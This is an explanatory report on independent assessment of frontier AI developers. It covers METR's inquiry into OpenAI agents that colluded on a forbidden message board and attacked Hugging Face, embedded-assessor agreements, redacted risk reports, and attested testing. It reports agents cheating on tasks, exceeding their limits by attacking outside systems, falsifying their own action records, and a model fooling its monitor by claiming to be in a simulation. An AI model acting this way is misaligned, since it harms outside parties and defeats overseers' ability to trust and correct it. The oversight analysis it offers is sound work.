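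About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the benchmark can't be broken in the way the instructions require. These agents looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a method for working out the answers, but wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without the attack.

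METR's account of the agents' motive differs from OpenAI's first one. An AI model reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. OpenAI had apparently named the less common motive, though the two overlap and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

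The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### What METR could not check

OpenAI had blocked access to the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, even for its own researchers. METR therefore couldn't run the model to test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. The agreed questions also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

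The chosen dates also left out important events. The activity that led to the attack began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. METR investigated neither the May activity nor the access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR had no role in confirming that report.

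Even within its scope, METR's investigation relied on imperfect evidence. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents. It sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably, and METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception. In at least 96 transcripts, agents also falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it might have missed a more skilful one. METR's count of agents on the message board is therefore more reliable than its account of why they joined the attack.

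Readers on the online forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to the terms of the investigation. One argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could remove material and refuse METR access next time. METR acknowledges that wanting developers to remain willing to invite investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

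The objection is strongest on the investigation's scope. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise, so readers can see where those gaps are. They are more likely to overlook the questions METR never got to ask, and may assume that an outside investigation of the incident covered OpenAI's safeguards. Still, METR corrected the account of the motive and published details that OpenAI had little reason to volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to give some outside assessors longer access.

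### What a developer should ask of a tester

The online shop's refund agent is far less dangerous than a model in a hacking exercise, but the firm that tests it may use such a model as the attacker. If that model is told to obtain a wrongful refund, it might find and attack the payment company's real website. The developer should therefore ask which AI tools the tester will use and which outside systems those tools could reach, as well as how the tester will protect the refund agent.

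Before every round of tests, the tester should show that the network is closed by trying to reach an outside address from the machine the attacking model will use and confirming that the attempt fails. A written assurance isn't enough, since Anthropic's prompt contained one. The developer should watch the check or repeat it. The test copy of the refund agent should also have a mail server that delivers only to test addresses. If the test can't run without the internet, the tester should allow a short list of addresses and block the rest.

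Tests need live monitoring, and someone needs the authority to stop a run at any hour. Irregular's exercises lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish its malicious package and doing so, so a monitor would have had plenty of time to step in. The monitor should watch network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor, which missed the attack.

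The contract and the prompt should both list the systems the tester may attack and forbid everything else. But the prompt can't replace a closed network. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder of the permitted targets made the model stop 90 per cent of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 per cent of the time if the model had taken three more turns after reading it. The tester should also confirm that the task is possible. Impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and AISI's faulty prompts made some of its tasks look impossible.

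The contract should require the tester, after an incident, to stop all related runs, preserve the logs, tell the developer within hours and help notify anyone affected. Anthropic informed Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. The parties should agree in advance who decides when testing may restart. At OpenAI, agents caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. The company approved new tests on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again the next day. Logs should be kept for at least a year, since Anthropic found the January incident only because it still had the transcripts in August.

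**Liability.** The public accounts of the Irregular incidents don't reveal who will pay for any damage, and the practices Anthropic published for testers don't cover the question. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days show the risk is "no longer hypothetical". A contract can divide the cost between developer and tester, for instance by making the tester pay if its network was open and the developer pay if its instructions were wrong. But an outside company that suffers damage hasn't signed that contract and may seek compensation from either of them. A small testing firm may also be unable to pay, so the developer should ask to see its insurance policy and check that it covers harm an AI agent causes to third parties.

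A one-person developer may not have the bargaining power to get all of this. They can still run the test copy on a machine of their own with the internet connection blocked, and let the tester work only there.

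## Independent assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI largely set the terms of outside assessments, whereas a one-person developer may have to accept a testing firm's terms. The two companies decide which models, records and employees an assessor can access, and until recently they could also stop an assessor from publishing. In September 2026 both promised to give outsiders much of the access their employees have. The agreements that followed vary widely, and METR's most detailed assessment of Anthropic was published without most of its best evidence.

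### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under terms usual at the time. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model, to a "railfree" version, and to the raw reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to METR's risk questionnaire.

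METR tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

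METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and concealment and had told METR about incidents inside the company, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. That argument looks weaker now, because the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face had begun in May, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered a small share of the agents involved. METR had warned in the same post that a test before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade the developer's monitoring. Establishing this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

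METR disclosed that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the post for confidential information but not alter its conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

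Outsiders had already tried working more closely with developers. In a March 2026 exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also uncovered new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

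Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that assessors have to be inside the company. Its main example is the Hugging Face attack, which arose long before OpenAI had a finished model to hand to a tester. Some of the worst risks may come from unreleased models that a company uses internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work, but METR's own caveats in June support its case.

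### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", with embedded assessors as the first step. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage proposing that each company give such a team "ongoing, employee-like access". The assessors would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

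Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarises it, this is a much weaker promise. An evaluation on the June terms, with remote access and a post that OpenAI had to approve, might well satisfy it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is plausibly true, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and that the agreements fall short of it. In September, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if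 their findings have little influence on real decisions.

Amodei compared the assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank can't remove them. Gyges correctly objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

### The agreements compared

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. On 15 October it announced METR's new access and named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator. Three sources describe the terms at OpenAI: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in part. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies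 the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor | Staff and duration | Scope | Access | Limits on publishing | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At Anthropic** | | | | | |
| METR | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessments | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | None for the November assessment, apart from free use of models |
| Accenture | Unclear; plans cover five years | Attacks on models, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Less than METR's | Stricter than METR's | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion |
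| SecureBio | Unclear | Presumably biological risks | Less than METR's | Stricter than METR's | Unclear |
| **At OpenAI** | | | | | |
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training records, flagged behaviour, staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Unclear; OpenAI supplies computing |
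| METR | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably the monitoring | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | As for Apollo | Unclear; METR lives on donations |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts, safety documents | As for Apollo, and no results on internal-only models | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
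| Goodfire | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internals of models in training | As for Apollo | Unclear |

METR has by far the widest access at Anthropic. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR employees have company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. This "employee-like" access was also limited during the assessment that METR published in November, most of which took place before the October announcement. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked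 from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

The four agreements at OpenAI each cover a narrower question. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the work, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will read about unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out an expert known for asking awkward questions, so it would help if Transluce published the number of people OpenAI turned down.

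The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem. Transluce will study at least one such model, and Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise from internal use. If that model behaves much worse than the released ones, the public report can't include the result. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some power over OpenAI but is part of the same organization. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

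Apollo was dissatisfied within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's announcement had promised models, training records, monitoring information and staff support. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI provided all of these for only a small part of one training run.

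The restriction makes some of Apollo's questions much harder to answer than others. With records from part of one run, Apollo may be able to judge whether that part rewarded a model for working against its developer. But it can't use those records to determine whether any model tried to do so during internal use, which is another of the four claims it agreed to assess. EconoTimes reports that researchers at Nightingale, another organisation, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

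These assessments give the online shop little direct help. None of the assessors set out to learn whether a stranger could get a refund by emailing a customer-support agent. Accenture's tests of safeguards come closest, while METR's work on monitoring concerns agents that the AI companies run for themselves. A shop might reasonably prefer a model from a supplier that allows independent assessments, but it still needs someone to test its own agent by attacking it.

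### What Apollo may repeat from conversations with staff

Apollo's six assessors will talk to OpenAI's researchers, but they may publish a researcher's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring program for two weeks during training. If the gap appears in the logs, Apollo can publish the finding even if OpenAI objects. If the logs for those weeks are missing or fall outside the agreed access, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to formally confirm the gap. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that it declined to confirm something, but they may never learn that the monitoring program was switched off.

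There are decent reasons for such a rule. An engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a company has a fair interest in who speaks for it. A formal confirmation is also worth more than a remark, because a company is held much more accountable for a false statement it confirmed in writing. But the rule is strictest for information that nobody wrote down, such as that a team skipped a planned test to meet a deadline, and assessors talk to staff largely to learn such things.

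A refusal is also hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline to confirm a statement because it is true and embarrassing, because it is false, or because confirming it would reveal a trade secret. Readers could judge better if they knew what OpenAI had declined to confirm, such as whether monitoring ran throughout training. "OpenAI declined one request for confirmation" is nearly useless on its own. Apollo says its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work is essential to the pilot. Its complaint about the narrow scope suggests that it will use that right.

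METR seems to have had more freedom at Anthropic. Its November assessment includes remarks from individual researchers without naming them. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more. Under Apollo's rule, such a remark would need formal confirmation from OpenAI or separate proof.

### METR's check of Anthropic's claim about misalignment

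In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On 20 October, METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July. METR thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

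These findings are compatible, but they support very different headlines. A shop whose refund agent can pay out only five euros is safe even if the agent obeys every stranger, but it stops being safe when a manager raises the limit to 500. METR's agreement with Anthropic has the same weakness, because it applies to the models of July 2026 and is little evidence about later ones, which keep getting more capable. Someone who reads only that METR "agreed that the risk was low" would miss this, and a developer has an obvious reason to quote only that part of the review.

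### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The risk reports also have a section on AI that helps build the next AI. If that makes research much faster, a company might develop AI with dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company has assessed what its current AI can do.

METR (2026) had already written in May that Anthropic's first attempt, the February report, did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

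In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could also read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators.

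The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference is only 1.5 per cent, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a third. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably imagine something like 1.5, and wouldn't know that Anthropic itself considered it plausible that the true figure had passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic did believe that the true figure was probably lower, so it wasn't hiding a result above 2, but it left out how close and how uncertain the result was.

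The wording matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose the threshold, assessed how close its models were to it, and decided how to phrase the result. Nobody could have noticed the problem without reading both versions of the report, and this is probably the best evidence so far that inside access is worth having.

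METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, drawing on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

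The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

| METR's analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
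| Main approach with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out choices such as how to model task difficulty, which change the result at least as much. The figure is lower when all developers are included, and METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

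These numbers measure how quickly the models improve, whatever the cause, while Anthropic's August statement was about AI's contribution. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. If the overall rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. An overall figure of 1.3 would give about 1.2, and a figure of 3 would give 2.6. METR's central guesses for October are therefore consistent with what Anthropic published in August, though the two may not have measured quite the same thing, and the range is far too wide to settle whether the company's figure is above or below 2.

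In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Working faster may not speed up research by as much, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had simply increased its computing power faster than before. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

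METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew this part of the assessment halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that nobody has verified the division, but they can't tell whether Anthropic had a practical reason or expected an unflattering answer.

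### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. METR reports it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

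That reliance is a bigger problem because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR writes that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. The METR team was not unanimous. Other experts might have read the same evidence and settled on 1.4 or 2.5, and the public can't see enough to choose between them.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

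Liam Byrne, chair of the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026) repeated both reasons and refused to give the committee the full report or the redacted material. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

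The reasons for the redactions are believable. Estimates of how much each kind of research contributes to progress would be valuable to competitors, and helping them speed up would work against Amodei's call to slow down. Assessors can also lose secrets. METR had two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic also let through a conclusion that many people will find alarming, so it evidently didn't use redactions to suppress bad news. But news that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before may please investors as well as worry regulators.

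Anthropic's reasons better explain withholding the evidence from the public than withholding it from the committee. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models and can take evidence in private. Anthropic would have to trust the committee's members and staff to keep the evidence secret, and it may doubt that they would. Anthropic could also take two other steps that White's letter does not offer. It could let a second assessor, bound by the same confidentiality terms as METR, read the same material and state whether it reached the same conclusion, or it could publish the figures in a year or two, when they would help competitors much less.

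These terms are still better than OpenAI's in June. OpenAI could have blocked METR's conclusions about risk if they relied on non-public information, and readers might never have known. Anthropic couldn't block the conclusions, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. METR used that right in the first paragraph of its post, so readers know about the removal, though not what was removed.

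### Money and ties between assessors and developers

Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with Accenture fits this standard poorly.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It's unclear how much of Anthropic's investment, if any, would go to Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation work, which includes attacking models and testing their safeguards.

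Accenture also sells services based on Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture business group dedicated to Claude, along with Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty found a serious danger in Claude, it would be reporting a defect in a product its parent company recommends to clients. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this business, so it may not strictly "depend" on Anthropic, but the people who run its Claude group surely have an interest in what Faculty finds. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

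Goodfire's position at OpenAI is closer to a supplier's than an assessor's. OpenAI says that Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs and that their main audience will be OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal suggests that Goodfire takes its independence seriously, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a relying party shouldn't treat it as an independent assessment of them.

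METR has the weakest financial ties to AI companies of the three. It is funded by donations and took no payment for the November assessment, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its personal ties are stronger. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

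Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside as an assessor under the independence rules for accountants, and concludes that it is not a meaningful check on Anthropic. He is persuasive about the ties and about METR's lack of power. But he wrote in mid-September, and METR has since published several findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, including the weakness of the misalignment report and the share of evidence METR had to leave out. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It can tell the public when Anthropic's account is wrong or incomplete, but unlike a bank supervisor, it can't force changes.

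### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Embedded assessors rely on employees who will speak to them openly. On 1 October, between Altman's pledge and the four agreements, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) says they were involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

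The three fired researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, replied in an open letter on 8 October. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also accused the company of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI, according to the AFP report in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

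OpenAI responded the next day that it had dismissed them after an investigation, that they had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that the decision was unrelated to their raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what permission they had or thought they had. A company is entitled to dismiss people who give away its secrets, even to a well-meaning nonprofit, and OpenAI could hardly invite assessors in if it had no control over what they learn. But safety researchers at these companies work with outside organisations as part of their jobs. If the boundary between cooperation and leaking was unclear, the three researchers may have crossed it in good faith, and OpenAI may sincerely believe they betrayed the company.

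Whoever is right, an engineer who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts may tell an assessor only what is already in the documents. The November agreements could help, because they make conversations with assessors part of an arrangement OpenAI has approved. It would help more if OpenAI listed in writing what staff may discuss with assessors and promised not to punish them for it. Apollo could also report how many employees it asked to interview, how many agreed, and whether an OpenAI manager or lawyer sat in.

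## Evidence that outsiders can check without trusting the assessor

Readers of METR's November assessment have to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic redacted. Some narrower claims require much less trust, because anyone with the right software can check them. An assessor can run a test inside protected hardware that signs the result. A model supplier can attach a cryptographic proof to a reply, showing which model produced it. A developer can also publish a mathematical proof about a piece of software, and a computer can check the proof line by line.

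### Running a test inside protected hardware

Suppose an assessor wants to test the online shop's refund agent with 1,000 hostile emails. The developer doesn't want to hand over the agent, and the assessor doesn't want to hand over the emails, because the developer could train the agent to recognise them. The shop can't tell whether either of them is reporting the score honestly. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks on hardware that keeps the model and the test data secret but lets auditors and users verify the result.

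The method relies on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, the kind of short code that Anthropic publishes for each finding in its vulnerability ledger. Changing a single character of a file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. Someone who publishes a file's hash has therefore committed to that file without revealing it. (An outsider could guess a very short file, such as one containing only the refund limit, by hashing every possible value, so people add a long random number first.)

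The other tool is the digital signature. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Anyone with the public key can check that the signer held the secret key and that nobody has altered the message since.

For the refund agent, the test could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the agent, including the model's weights, its instructions and the harness. The assessor publishes a hash of the emails and the scoring rules.
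2. Both sides read the code of the test program and agree on it.
3. The program starts in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner should be unable to read or change.
4. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is remote attestation. Each side checks the signature from a distance, then sends its files in encrypted form.
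5. The program confirms that the files match the published hashes, runs the test, and signs a short record with the hashes, the date and the score.
6. The shop checks the signatures against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes.

The shop can confirm that this program ran these tests on this agent and produced this score, without ever seeing the agent's code or the emails. If the live agent also runs in protected hardware, the shop can ask for its attestation and check that the agent answering customers has the same hash as the tested one.

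AI companies have other reasons to want such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that must pass a check that they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. One aim is to protect the model's weights from theft. A supplier that already runs its models this way could probably add attested tests fairly easily.

Many small developers can't use the method without help from the model's supplier. They reach a model such as Claude over the internet and don't have its weights, so they can't load it into the protected machine. Developers who build on an open-weight model don't have this problem.

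A signed score can also be the best of many runs. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test, a developer who runs the test 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one pass, and the signature on it will be genuine. The assessor should therefore control when the test runs and publish every result, or the program should keep a count of runs that the developer can't reset.

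### Trust in the hardware maker

With attestation, the shop relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the assessor. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side channels (indirect ways to learn a secret, such as timing a calculation). Someone who stole the keys could sign a record of a test that never ran.

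*Attestable Audits* acknowledges this dependence and cites BadRAM, an attack on protected memory. Such an attack makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so a program outside the protected area can reach data inside it. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates. An attestation can include the version of the chip's built-in software, so the shop should reject results from a machine that lacks the latest fixes.

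Physical tampering is a bigger concern. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, attestation on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, is practical now, but its declared threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a company that rents the chip in a guarded data centre, but in a security assessment the machine may belong to the developer, who wants a good score and has unsupervised access to the hardware for as long as they like. The test should run on a machine that neither the developer nor the assessor can physically access.

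Even with these weaknesses, the shop is probably better off. The manufacturer has no stake in whether a particular refund agent passes, and it would risk a far larger business by forging results. The main danger is an undiscovered flaw, which is easier to accept than the risk that an assessor will favor a developer it hopes will hire it again.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

A test result is weak evidence about the shop's agent if the supplier later uses a different model to answer the agent's requests. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem without special hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions two ways a user might get the wrong model: a routing service might secretly substitute another one to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the text on its way to the user. Users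 can't reliably detect either by reading the replies.

FlashProve uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a toy example. Someone uses a program to add two secret numbers, then publishes the total, 5, with a proof. Anyone can verify that the program produced 5, but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In FlashProve, the secret inputs are the model's weights, and the public result is its reply.

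Checking a calculation can be easier than doing it. One example is a classic method for checking matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation. Suppose a supplier claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The customer can instead pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*, which takes about 50 million. If *C* is wrong, the two sides agree at most half the time, so a false claim has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 such checks, each with a new random column.

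FlashProve is far more elaborate, because it has to link all the steps of the model's calculation, and the customer doesn't have the matrices. But using it would be fairly simple. The supplier first computes a fingerprint of the weights, which works like a hash but also lets later proofs refer to the weights without revealing them. For each reply, the supplier produces a proof that those weights generate that text from that prompt. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint on an ordinary computer.

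Anthropic's team tested this on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Computing the fingerprint, once per model | About 39 minutes; covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs on one H100 | About 110 tokens (pieces of words) per second |
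| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 21 seconds on one processor thread |
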